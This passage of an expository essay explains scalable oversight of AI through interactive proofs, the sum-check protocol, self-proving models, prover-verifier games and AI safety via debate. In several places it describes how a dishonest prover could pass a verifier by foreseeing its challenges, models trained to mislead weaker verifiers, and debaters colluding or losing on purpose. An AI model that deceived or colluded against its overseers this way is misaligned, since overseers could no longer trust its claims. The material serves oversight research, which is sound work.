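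Designers can sometimes build a safe default where none exists. An automatic system could respond to every rejection by cutting off the same district and stabilising the rest of the grid. The "reject" column would then hold a single outcome again, and the counting bound would no longer apply. That outcome would still be a blackout, and whether it is acceptable depends on whether the district has a hospital. A safe default is very easy to provide for a program that nobody has run yet or a design that nobody has built. It is much harder to find one for an aircraft in flight or a grid that is already failing, so the objection still largely applies in those cases.

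### The verdict itself

Two responses are enough where the default is safe. But Ashby simply assumes that his vetoer receives the correct "good" or "bad" signal for every state of T. On a real grid, even with an agreed definition of a good plan, someone has to work out whether a particular plan meets it. With 1,024 plans, a team could study each one in advance and give the engineer a list of the 16 good ones. But if the AI can include or leave out each of ten thousand switching steps, there are 2^10,000 possible plans, too many to study. The engineer would need a procedure that gives the right verdict on a plan nobody has seen before, in the time she has, and the gate does not show that any such procedure exists.

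## The reply that checking an answer can cost less than finding it

### Answers that are their own evidence

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a formula joins yes-or-no variables with AND, OR and NOT, and we want to know whether any setting of the variables makes it true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 settings, about 1.3 × 10^30, and every known method takes exponential time on the worst formulas. But a computer can check a proposed setting in one pass through the formula. Similarly, multiplying 101 by 103 is easier than finding the factors of 10,403, and nobody knows how to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

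The working setting and the factors are both certificates of the kind used to define NP. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares the verifier to someone reading a proof in a book, who can't ask the author to explain a step.

Suppose the engineer counts a plan as good if, according to an agreed model of the grid, no line exceeds its limit at any step. The plan is then its own certificate. With 10,000 steps and 5,000 lines, her computer has to work out the loads and make 50 million comparisons, which is a small job however long the AI spent looking for the plan.

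This gap between finding and checking rests partly on the conjecture that P does not equal NP. If they were equal, a machine could find certificates in polynomial time too. The gap is certain in some simpler settings. Finding the one marked card among a million face-down cards can take a million looks, while confirming that a given card is marked takes one. But a machine can see the whole of a formula, and nobody has ruled out a shortcut that uses this to find a certificate quickly.

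Another limit is that a problem can have short certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. Values for a formula's variables that make it true prove that it can be true, but nobody knows a comparably short way to show that all possible values fail, and most researchers doubt that there is one. For factorisation, both answers have certificates, because the full list of a number's prime factors shows whether or not it has a factor below some limit.

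Safety claims are often of the "no" kind, such as the claim that no combination of ten line failures will black out the hospital. One bad combination would refute it, but 5,000 lines have about 2.7 × 10^30 combinations of ten, too many for the engineer to try.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, changed the model by letting the verifier ask questions and toss coins. The coins are essential because if the verifier's questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work out the entire conversation beforehand and write it down. The transcript would then be an ordinary certificate, which the verifier could check without asking any questions.

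In a standard example, a verifier uses random questions to check a claim that it can't check alone. The prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it started from. If the networks are different, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. After twenty rounds, a false claim survives with a probability of about one in a million.

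This protocol works only if the verifier keeps its coin tosses secret. In Babai's public-coin version, the prover sees each toss as soon as the verifier makes it, and the verifier's messages are simply random choices. Wu notes in *The sum-check protocol* that any protocol with secret coins has a public-coin equivalent with only two extra rounds. Wu also explains why the conversation may have to be long. Any fixed number of public-coin rounds can be compressed into one, and if such short exchanges could certify every "no" answer to an NP question, a large family of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct would collapse.

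### The sum-check protocol on a small example

The sum-check protocol uses a long conversation with public coins. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all settings of its variables to 0 or 1, and the verifier checks the claim without adding up all the terms.

Let the polynomial be g = x₁x₂ + x₃, where each variable is 0 or 1. Of the eight possible settings, x₁x₂ equals 1 in two and x₃ equals 1 in four, so the true sum of g over all settings is 6. All the arithmetic takes place in a field of 101 elements, the whole numbers from 0 to 100, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101.

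In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ as an unknown X and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. This gives 0 + 1 + X + (X + 1), or 2X + 2. The prover sends this polynomial to the verifier, which checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. They do, since 2 + 4 = 6. The verifier then picks a random challenge from the field, say 5, and evaluates the polynomial there to get 12.

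The prover now has to show that g adds up to 12 when x₁ is fixed at 5. It leaves x₂ as the unknown, adds up over x₃ and sends 10X + 1. The process repeats until every variable has a random value:

| Round | Honest polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Value at the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 10X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 30 | 301, or 99 |
| 3 | X + 49 | 49 + 50 = 99 | 80 | 129, or 28 |

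At the end, the verifier computes g itself at the single point (5, 30, 80). The result is 150 + 80 = 230, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 101. This matches the last value in the table, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose that the prover claims the sum is 7. It can't send 2X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 6 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send some other straight line whose two values add up to 7, such as 3X + 2. With the same challenges, the conversation might go like this:

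| Round | Dishonest polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Value at the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3X + 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 15X + 1 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 30 | 451, or 47 |
| 3 | 50X + 49 | 49 + 99 = 148, or 47 | 80 | 4,049, or 9 |

Every earlier check passes, but the verifier computes g at (5, 30, 80) as before and gets 28 instead of 9, so it rejects.

The prover can escape detection only through a lucky challenge. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges gives the false line the same value as the true one. The lines in the second table meet the true ones only at X = 0. If the first challenge had been 0, the prover would have been left with a true claim and could have answered honestly from then on. It gets three such chances, each with probability at most 1/101, so it escapes detection with probability at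 most 3/101, or about 3%.

The verifier must also check that each polynomial is a straight line. Otherwise the prover could open with 2X + 3 − X^100, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 4, which add up to 7. In this field X^100 equals 1 for every X except 0, so the polynomial agrees with 2X + 2 at 100 of the 101 possible challenges, and a verifier that skipped this check would be fooled almost every time.

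With three variables the verifier saves no work, because it could add the eight terms itself. With n variables there are 2^n terms but only n rounds. If no variable appears to a power above d, the soundness error is at most nd divided by the size of the field. For 100 variables, d = 3 and a field with more than 2^100 elements, the error is less than 3 × 10^−28. The verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once.

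### From formulas to polynomials

To use the protocol on claims in logic, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan turned formulas into polynomials, a step called arithmetisation. "True" becomes 1 and "false" becomes 0. NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The formula "(x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃" then becomes x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃. Its sum over the eight settings is 5, the number of settings that make the formula true. (The polynomial in the worked example gave 6 because it counts the setting with three 1s twice.)

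A formula that no setting satisfies has a sum of zero, so the prover can certify a "no" by running the protocol on the claim that the sum is zero. The field must have more elements than there are settings, so that a positive count can't wrap round to zero. If the engineer's grid model can be written as a formula that is true whenever a set of ten failures blacks out the hospital, she can check the claim that no such set exists, even though nobody knows a short certificate for it.

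Arithmetisation works because it spreads errors out. Two formulas with 100 variables may disagree at only one setting of those variables, which a test at random settings would almost never find. Their polynomials can also be compared at points where the variables take values other than 0 and 1, and a difference is much easier to find there. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of degree d that isn't identically zero equals zero at no more than a fraction d/|F| of the points in a field with |F| elements. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore disagree almost everywhere if the field is much larger than d. In the simplest case, two different straight lines meet at no more than one point.

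Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, use the technique to give interactive proofs for the whole polynomial-time hierarchy. This is the family of questions with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". One example is whether there is a plan such that, for every combination of faults, there is a repair that keeps the hospital supplied. Ashby's question whether a regulator can always reach an acceptable outcome has this form too, since it asks whether every row of the table has an acceptable cell. (The comparison with Ashby is an inference.)

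Shamir then removed the limit on the number of alternations. Any question in PSPACE can be translated into a formula with some number of alternations, so IP, the class of questions with interactive proofs, contains PSPACE. He too turned the quantifiers into arithmetic. If p(x) is the polynomial for a statement about x, "for every x" becomes p(0) × p(1), and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)).

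Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the statement is "for every x there is a y different from x". The polynomial x + y − 2xy equals 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they are the same. Replacing "there is a y" with arithmetic gives 1 − x(1 − x), or 1 − x + x². This equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, and "for every x" multiplies those two values to give 1, so the statement is true. If the order is changed to "there is a y such that every x differs from it", the first step gives y(1 − y), which is 0 at both values of y, so the statement is false.

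In this example the highest power of x rose from 1 to 2. Each quantifier can double the degree in each remaining variable, so after 100 quantifiers a polynomial could have about 2^100 coefficients, far too many for the verifier to read. The remedy is to replace every higher power of x with x, which lowers the degree in x to at most 1 and leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged, because x² = x at both points. Here it turns 1 − x + x² into the constant 1.

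Since the two polynomials differ at other points, the verifier has to check the replacement in a separate round. Suppose it is checking the claim that the reduced polynomial equals 1 at X = 5. The prover sends the unreduced one, 1 − X + X². The verifier finds that this polynomial equals 1 at both 0 and 1, and that the straight line through those values also equals 1 at X = 5. It then draws a new challenge, say 9, and goes on to check the claim that the unreduced polynomial equals 73 there. In the usual version of the proof, a formula with 100 quantified variables takes 5,050 of these reduction rounds and 100 rounds for the quantifiers, which would be tedious for a person but is easy for a computer.

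### Why PSPACE is the limit

No single-prover protocol with a polynomial-time verifier can decide a problem outside PSPACE, because a machine with a polynomial amount of memory can simulate the whole interaction. The possible conversations form a tree of polynomial depth. On the verifier's turns, the machine averages over the coin tosses, and on the prover's turns, it takes the message with the best chance of acceptance. By exploring one branch at a time and reusing its memory, it can compute the best possible prover's chance of success, and so whether the claim is true. The result also holds when the verifier's coins are secret, though the calculation is more complicated. Together with Shamir's theorem, this gives IP = PSPACE.

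The limit comes from the verifier, so a more intelligent prover wouldn't raise it. If the verifier can question two provers who can't communicate with each other, the limit rises to the class NEXP, whose problems may have exponentially long certificates.

IP = PSPACE establishes, without relying on any conjecture, that a polynomial-time verifier can check every claim in PSPACE. It does not prove that checking takes less computation than finding, because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different. If they were the same, the verifier could answer all these questions without a prover. It is widely believed that the verifier could not find the answers by itself.

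Interaction doesn't make every proof shorter either. For claims in NP, ZKProof (2020) notes that the sum-check protocol needs at least about as much communication as sending the certificate, and that there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can do much better. Argument systems, which give a weaker guarantee, can do much better by using cryptography, but an engineer who relied on one would be assuming that the AI couldn't break the cryptography.

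### Provers that finish in a reasonable time

The honest prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time. With 100 variables, the first sum-check message is a sum over 2^99 settings. A computer that did 10^18 additions a second would need about 20,000 years to work it out directly. An AI can be far more capable than the engineer and still be unable to do this. Her verifier would then reject true claims as well as false ones.

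A prover can easily write out every step of a calculation, but the verifier then has a lot to check. MIT's lecture notes *sumcheck* remark that we don't expect every calculation of T steps to have a classical proof much shorter than T. Doubly-efficient interactive proofs avoid this limit. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier does far less work than the calculation would take.

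In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced a protocol that treats the calculation as a circuit of simple arithmetic gates arranged in layers. The prover begins with a claim about the output. One run of sum-check turns this into a claim about a random combination of the values in the layer below. This repeats layer by layer down to the input, which the verifier reads for itself. For a circuit with 50 layers of about a million gates each, the sum for one layer runs over about 40 variables, because it takes 20 bits to name each of the two gates that feed a given gate. The verifier therefore goes through about 2,000 short rounds instead of recomputing 50 million gates.

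The circuit must be shallow, and its wiring must be regular enough for the verifier to evaluate a description of it quickly. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) summarises two results. The 2008 protocol covers polynomial-size circuits of very low depth, with a verifier that runs in nearly linear time. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later found a protocol with a constant number of rounds for any problem solvable in polynomial time and sublinear memory.

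This could let the engineer check that the AI had run an agreed grid simulation correctly, without rerunning it herself. It would not help the AI find a good plan, which may still be very hard. Some verification software already uses interactive proofs. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that can certify its results interactively. A model checker is a program that determines whether a system's design meets a specification.

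### Training a model to be the prover

A textbook honest prover follows its instructions exactly, but a trained model approximates whatever its training rewarded. Amit and colleagues ask whether such a model can learn to convince a fixed verifier that people have written by hand and proved sound. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then gets the verifier to accept it.

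"Usually" refers to an average over some distribution of questions, but the verifier's soundness holds for every question and every prover. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β and has soundness error s, the model is correct with probability at least β − s. The average matters less than it does for an ordinary model, because the user learns which answers have a proof.

The experiment in *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, z₁ and z₂. For 92 and 78, the answer is 2 and the proof is −11 and 13, since −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. The verifier checks this sum and that 2 divides both numbers. These checks are enough because every common divisor of 92 and 78 also divides the sum, so none can be larger than 2. The same argument works for any pair of numbers, so the soundness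 error is zero.

The researchers trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitation of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitation of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

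A model can be good at answering correctly but much worse at proving its answers. The model in the second row got only 1.2% of its answers wrong but failed to prove 39.7% of them, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. In the last row, about 65% were. A rejection from these verifiers is therefore weak evidence of an error, and it can do harm where the default outcome is bad.

The model learned slowly from the verifier's rewards. In one run, the researchers started with a model that could prove about 40% of its answers and needed four million training steps to bring it to nearly 80%. Showing the model some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding a greatest common divisor, worked much better. The model also proved answers that needed more steps than its training examples had shown, so it had learned more than how to copy the algorithm up to the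 length of those examples.

Euclid's algorithm needs fewer than twenty divisions for numbers of this size, so the verifier could easily have found the answer itself. Each new task would also need its own model. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs for a sound verifier with little loss of accuracy, but not that a model will find proofs for questions its overseers can't answer.

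Rewarding a model when a checking program accepts its output has since become a common way to train language models. Lambert and colleagues introduced one such method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in late 2024. Amit and colleagues count it as an implementation of their own method, and list later uses in medicine, computer vision and robotics. But Paradise, who worked on the original experiment, says the verifiers in this later work have "rarely been provably sound". For example, a program that runs ten tests on a piece of code can accept code that would fail an eleventh. Such rewards can make a model much better at a task without guaranteeing that any particular answer is correct.

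### Training the verifier as well

For many tasks nobody can write a sound verifier by hand, so Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well as the prover in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. In their game, the verifier is rewarded for reaching the right verdict, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. They prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is close to a particular equilibrium of the game, in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then chooses its best response. The verifier has to do well even on the worst input.

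Ordinary training doesn't reliably find such an equilibrium, so the experiments test how close it gets. In the first, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten dots were the same apart from their labels. A verifier that could question the prover learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, and the prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone. A protocol in which the prover sent one message and the verifier couldn't ask anything brought no improvement. This fits the theory, though Hammond and Adam-Day attribute it mainly to the task, which can be solved by a simple method based on questions.

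In the second experiment, which is closer to the engineer's problem, GPT-4o is the prover and tries to persuade a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, that a Python program meets its specification. Half of the programs contain a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, the verifiers in the two most successful protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained without a prover. There were also fewer programs that they misjudged in all ten attempts.

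Some of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rejected too often. When the researchers changed the training method to correct this, its accuracy rose considerably, while the interactive protocols' accuracy changed little and in some cases fell. The change also improved every protocol's results on the hardest cases. Hammond and Adam-Day say that nobody should take the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety, and they point out that it involves training a capable model to mislead a weaker one.

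*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) refines the goal of earlier work by separating two properties of a prover, correctness and checkability. A prover is correct if all its answers are right, and checkable if some verifier accepts its right answers and can't be tricked into accepting a wrong one. Such a verifier can be shown to exist for the greatest common divisor. For programs that must meet a specification in ordinary English, the experiments can show only that a trained verifier resisted the provers it was matched with.

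### What the theorems assume

All these soundness guarantees against an unlimited prover assume that it can't foresee the verifier's coin tosses. In sum-check the coins can be public, but the verifier must toss them after the prover sends its polynomial. Suppose the prover in the worked example had known that the first challenge would be 5. It could have claimed a sum of 7 and sent 58X + 25. The values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 83, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101, and the value at 5 is 12, the same as for the true polynomial. The prover could then have answered truthfully in the remaining rounds and passed every check. A verifier that reused challenges from an earlier run would have the same weakness.

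The theorems also assume that the verifier follows its procedure exactly. This is reasonable for a short program, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of the protocol's security, although the proof doesn't cover the machine that runs the program or the people who maintain it. The assumption is much stronger when the verifier is a person. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most earlier work on checking model outputs assumes that the checker works correctly. Zhang and Sedoc (2025) modelled a conversation between a person and a language model as an interactive proof, and assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds.

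Finally, someone has to state the claim exactly. In the last step of sum-check, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a point such as (5, 30, 80), where the variables no longer mean "yes" or "no". It can do this because it has the formula. The engineer can say whether a blackout is acceptable when the hospital loses power and when it does not, but not when "the hospital loses power" has the value 80. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that these methods apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions, and that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement.

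## Debate with two competing provers and a human judge

Debate adds a second prover, so the engineer only has to answer ordinary questions, such as whether a particular blackout is acceptable. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

### The game

In the simplest version, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, try to convince a human judge, who plays the part of the verifier:

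1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one's gain is the other's loss.

Nobody tells either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. One model can play both sides, as Go programs do when they train against themselves. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

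In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

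Each reply attacks the one before it, so the debate follows a single path through the possible arguments for and against each place. These arguments form a tree that may be far too large to read. The path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters make their best moves. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question in any given setting.

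### Quantified formulas as games

An earlier example was the statement "for every x there is a y different from x", where x and y can each be 0 or 1. In a debate about it, Bob, who denies the statement, chooses x, and then Alice, who defends it, chooses y. She can always pick the other number and win, so the statement is true. If the statement is "there is a y such that every x differs from it", Alice has to choose first. Bob can then copy her choice and win, so the statement is false.

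The same method works for any formula of this kind. Alice sets the "there is" variables and Bob sets the "for every" variables, in the order the variables appear. The judge then checks whether the formula holds for the values they chose. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does; otherwise, Bob can win whatever Alice does. Each debate produces only one setting of the variables, so the judge evaluates the formula once, however many settings are possible.

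Every question in PSPACE can be translated into such a formula, so debate with perfect play can settle all of them. As with a single prover, debate can't settle any others if the judge runs in polynomial time, because a machine with polynomial memory can simulate the whole game. Together, these results give the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE.

Many useful debates need only a few moves. For example, one debate might test the claim that no combination of ten line failures will black out the hospital. Bob names ten lines, and the engineer's computer checks only that combination. If the engineer wants to know whether some plan would prevent every such blackout, Alice names a plan before Bob names his lines. But if a damaging combination exists and Bob can't find it, the engineer will accept a false claim.

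Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies, since they don't expect any trained model to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's limited computing power need not be the bottleneck.

### Why the single-prover theorem fails for human judgement

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a blackout, giving 1,024 possible descriptions, and the engineer can say whether each one is acceptable. Exactly one polynomial with no variable above the first power matches all her answers. At the end of sum-check, she would need that polynomial's value at a random point such as (5, 30, 80, …).

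That value is a weighted sum of all 1,024 of her answers, and none of the weights is zero unless one of the ten coordinates is 0 or 1. She would have to answer every question to calculate it, which the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary. The AI could calculate it for her, but she would have no quick way to check the result.

A theorem relativises if it still holds when all the parties can query the same arbitrary oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) lists IP = PSPACE among the classical theorems that do not relativise. When the oracle gives random answers, single-prover proofs almost certainly can't reach all of PSPACE. DEBATE = PSPACE does relativise, because the debaters only set variables to 0 or 1 and the judge therefore only has to answer ordinary questions.

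Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote a heuristic from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body: a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful, and someone may yet find a way to use them in AI safety. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think this implausible for the methods behind IP = PSPACE, because one would essentially have to "read the code" of human judgement.

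The rule also matters only when the verifier relies on a person or something equally opaque, so it does not apply to Amit and colleagues' check of greatest common divisors, where the verifier is a short program. A result that relativises may still be useless, because an oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits but not the limits of the AI's own intuition.

The oracle changes the kind of provers needed for each class of questions:

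| Class of questions | Without an oracle | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but can't communicate | Two competing provers with cross-examination |

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that can't see what the other copies have said. Suppose Alice claims to have a clash-free timetable for 2^100 classes, with rules that fit in a short program. She could never write out the whole timetable. Bob names two classes that clash, and the judge asks one copy of Alice when the first class meets and another copy when the second meets.

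If the judge put both questions to the same Alice, she could adjust her second answer to fit the first. Separate copies can't do this, so Alice is in effect committed to one complete timetable. If no clash-free timetable exists, hers must contain a clash for Bob to find. Running a fresh copy of a language model is easy, since it only requires removing the earlier messages from the model's input.

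### The parity of 1,024 human judgements

Suppose a person must answer yes or no to each of 1,024 questions, numbered 0 to 1,023, and the engineer wants to know whether the number of yeses is odd. The example is contrived, but the result is hard to check because changing any single answer changes it. If an AI listed all 1,024 answers and one was false, a judge who checked 100 of them at random would miss the false one about nine times in ten.

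Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the number of primes in a range, in which Alice states the count for each half and Bob says which half is wrong. The same method works here. Suppose the true number of yeses is even, but Alice claims it is odd. She has to say whether the number is odd or even in each half of the list, and her two answers must be consistent with her claim about the whole. Exactly one of them must then be false. Bob says which, Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on. If her false answer is about question 613, the debate goes like this:

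| Round | Half that Bob disputes | Bob's bit | Questions still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper | 1 | 512–1,023 |
| 2 | Lower | 0 | 512–767 |
| 3 | Lower | 0 | 512–639 |
| 4 | Upper | 1 | 576–639 |
| 5 | Upper | 1 | 608–639 |
| 6 | Lower | 0 | 608–623 |
| 7 | Lower | 0 | 608–615 |
| 8 | Upper | 1 | 612–615 |
| 9 | Lower | 0 | 612–613 |
| 10 | Upper | 1 | 613 |

After ten rounds, Alice has made a claim about a single question. The judge answers that question herself and finds that Alice was wrong. If Alice had told the truth throughout, every route Bob could take would have ended at a true claim, and she would have won.

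The judge has given one answer instead of 1,024. Bob supplied the ten bits that locate the error, 1001100101, which is binary for 613. In Ashby's terms, Bob has selected one of 1,024 possibilities and left the judge a single yes-or-no question, though this comparison is an inference. She doesn't have to trust his directions, because he loses if he points to a true claim.

Bob's ability therefore works for the overseer here, contrary to the objection's first premise, which treats the AI only as a disturbance.

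### Debaters with limited time

The debaters in the PSPACE theorem have unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, an honest Alice has to know how many primes there are in a range that may be astronomically large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time.

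Suppose the task is a computation with T steps that uses S bits of memory and asks the oracle questions of l bits. The costs grow as follows:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination with noisy answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

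In the halving protocol, Alice states what the machine's memory contains halfway through the computation, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. A computation of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. With cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one incorrect step, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. For the parity question, Alice would write down whether the running count was odd or even after each answer, and Bob would name question 613.

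An honest debater always wins in these two protocols, but both assume the oracle gives the same answer every time. Human judgement varies, and a dishonest Alice could exploit this by choosing outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely together. The protocol for noisy answers therefore requires her to state the probability of a yes at each step. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number that the other can't predict, and the two numbers together determine the outcome.

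Bob can stop the debate and challenge any of these probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study and says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the proportion who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. An honest debater wins under this protocol at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer.

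K measures how sensitive the result is to the oracle's answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The protocol reduces the judge's work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

Parity fails this test. If each of 1,024 answers has a tiny probability δ of flipping, the parity flips with probability nearly 1,024δ. K is therefore about 1,024, and K² is over a million, so the judge would do better to answer all 1,024 questions herself.

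Even a constant number of queries can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one challenge takes about 20 million samples (192 × 150² × ln 100). The constants were convenient for the proof, and a more careful design could presumably lower them, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

In the version closest to the engineer's problem, Alice supplies both the plan and an argument that it will work. This barely changes the amount of work required. But the method works only for arguments that people could check in full if they had enough time, and a very capable AI might reach its conclusion by a computation that has no such written argument. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the human judgements are wrong on some questions.

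### How much the judge has to read

The table above counts the judge's oracle queries separately from her reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every bit she reads, whether from the debate or the input. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that always allows her to reach a correct verdict.

If a circuit with s two-input gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs, which take three more bits.

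If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits. Suppose she reads only ten, and decides where to look next after seeing each one. Each bit is 0 or 1, so she has one possible place to look first, at most two second, at most four third, and so on, for at most 1,023 places in total. If the answer is the parity of 1,024 input bits, there is at least one she can never read. The result of a perfectly played debate can't depend on that bit, so it can't always match the parity, which depends on every bit.

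The judge therefore needs at least 11 bits for this problem. A circuit of 1,023 gates, each finding the parity of two bits, shows that 13 are enough. Choosing at random where to look doesn't help much, because a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or seven in this case.

The argument resembles Ashby's, because both count what a limited party can distinguish. Ashby counts a regulator's responses, however, and this bound counts the places where a judge might look, while her verdict remains a single yes or no. (The comparison is an inference.)

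The lower bound is consistent with the parity debate, where the judge answered only one question but also had to read Bob's ten bits. The bound holds however long the debate is and however capable the debaters are, but only for problems whose answer depends on every bit of the input. If the answer is just the first bit of a million, for example, the judge can read it directly.

The main theorem in the same work is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is close to the lower bound, and their upper bound can be higher. For example, if checking the original debate takes a circuit of n³ gates, the upper bound is 63 bits, which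 is still very little to read. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how queries about human values would change it.

### An honest debater who is able to win

A false claim almost always fails in a single-prover proof, whatever the prover does, but in a debate this depends on Bob arguing for the truth and playing well. Chen and colleagues say the two systems must have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them must be truthful. They doubt that this is realistic. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, also call the honesty of one debater a strong assumption, and explain that this assumption lets debate avoid a known limit on what a single prover can prove efficiently.

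The scoring is supposed to provide the incentive, since Bob wins by exposing Alice's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but saw that they could then collude by telling lies that agree with each other. Competitive scoring removes that reward. But it doesn't guarantee that the trained systems will care only about their scores, and if Bob deliberately points to a true claim, the judge can't tell that he lost on purpose.

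An honest Bob can also lose because he doesn't know where the error is. In each round of the parity debate, exactly one of the two halves contains a false claim, so if he guesses every time, his chance of reaching question 613 is 1 in 1,024.

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of oracle queries that Bob and the judge must make between them, whatever method they use. Suppose Alice's argument splits into smaller claims through d levels, and each claim at the bottom depends on a different question. Let ρ measure how sensitive each step is to errors in the claims below it. To be wrong with probability at most ε, Bob and the judge need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries. For the parity debate, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so an error rate of 10% requires at least 820 queries. The judge can make just one query only because Bob already knows, or can predict, how people would answer most of the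 other questions.

Bob needs less knowledge when the argument is less sensitive. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by picking one of them at random. Li and colleagues turn this into a protocol in which Bob can also win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. He needs to understand the structure of her argument, but he doesn't need to know which part is false. His chance of success shrinks with each additional level of argument, so the debaters have to repeat the debate enough times to compensate.

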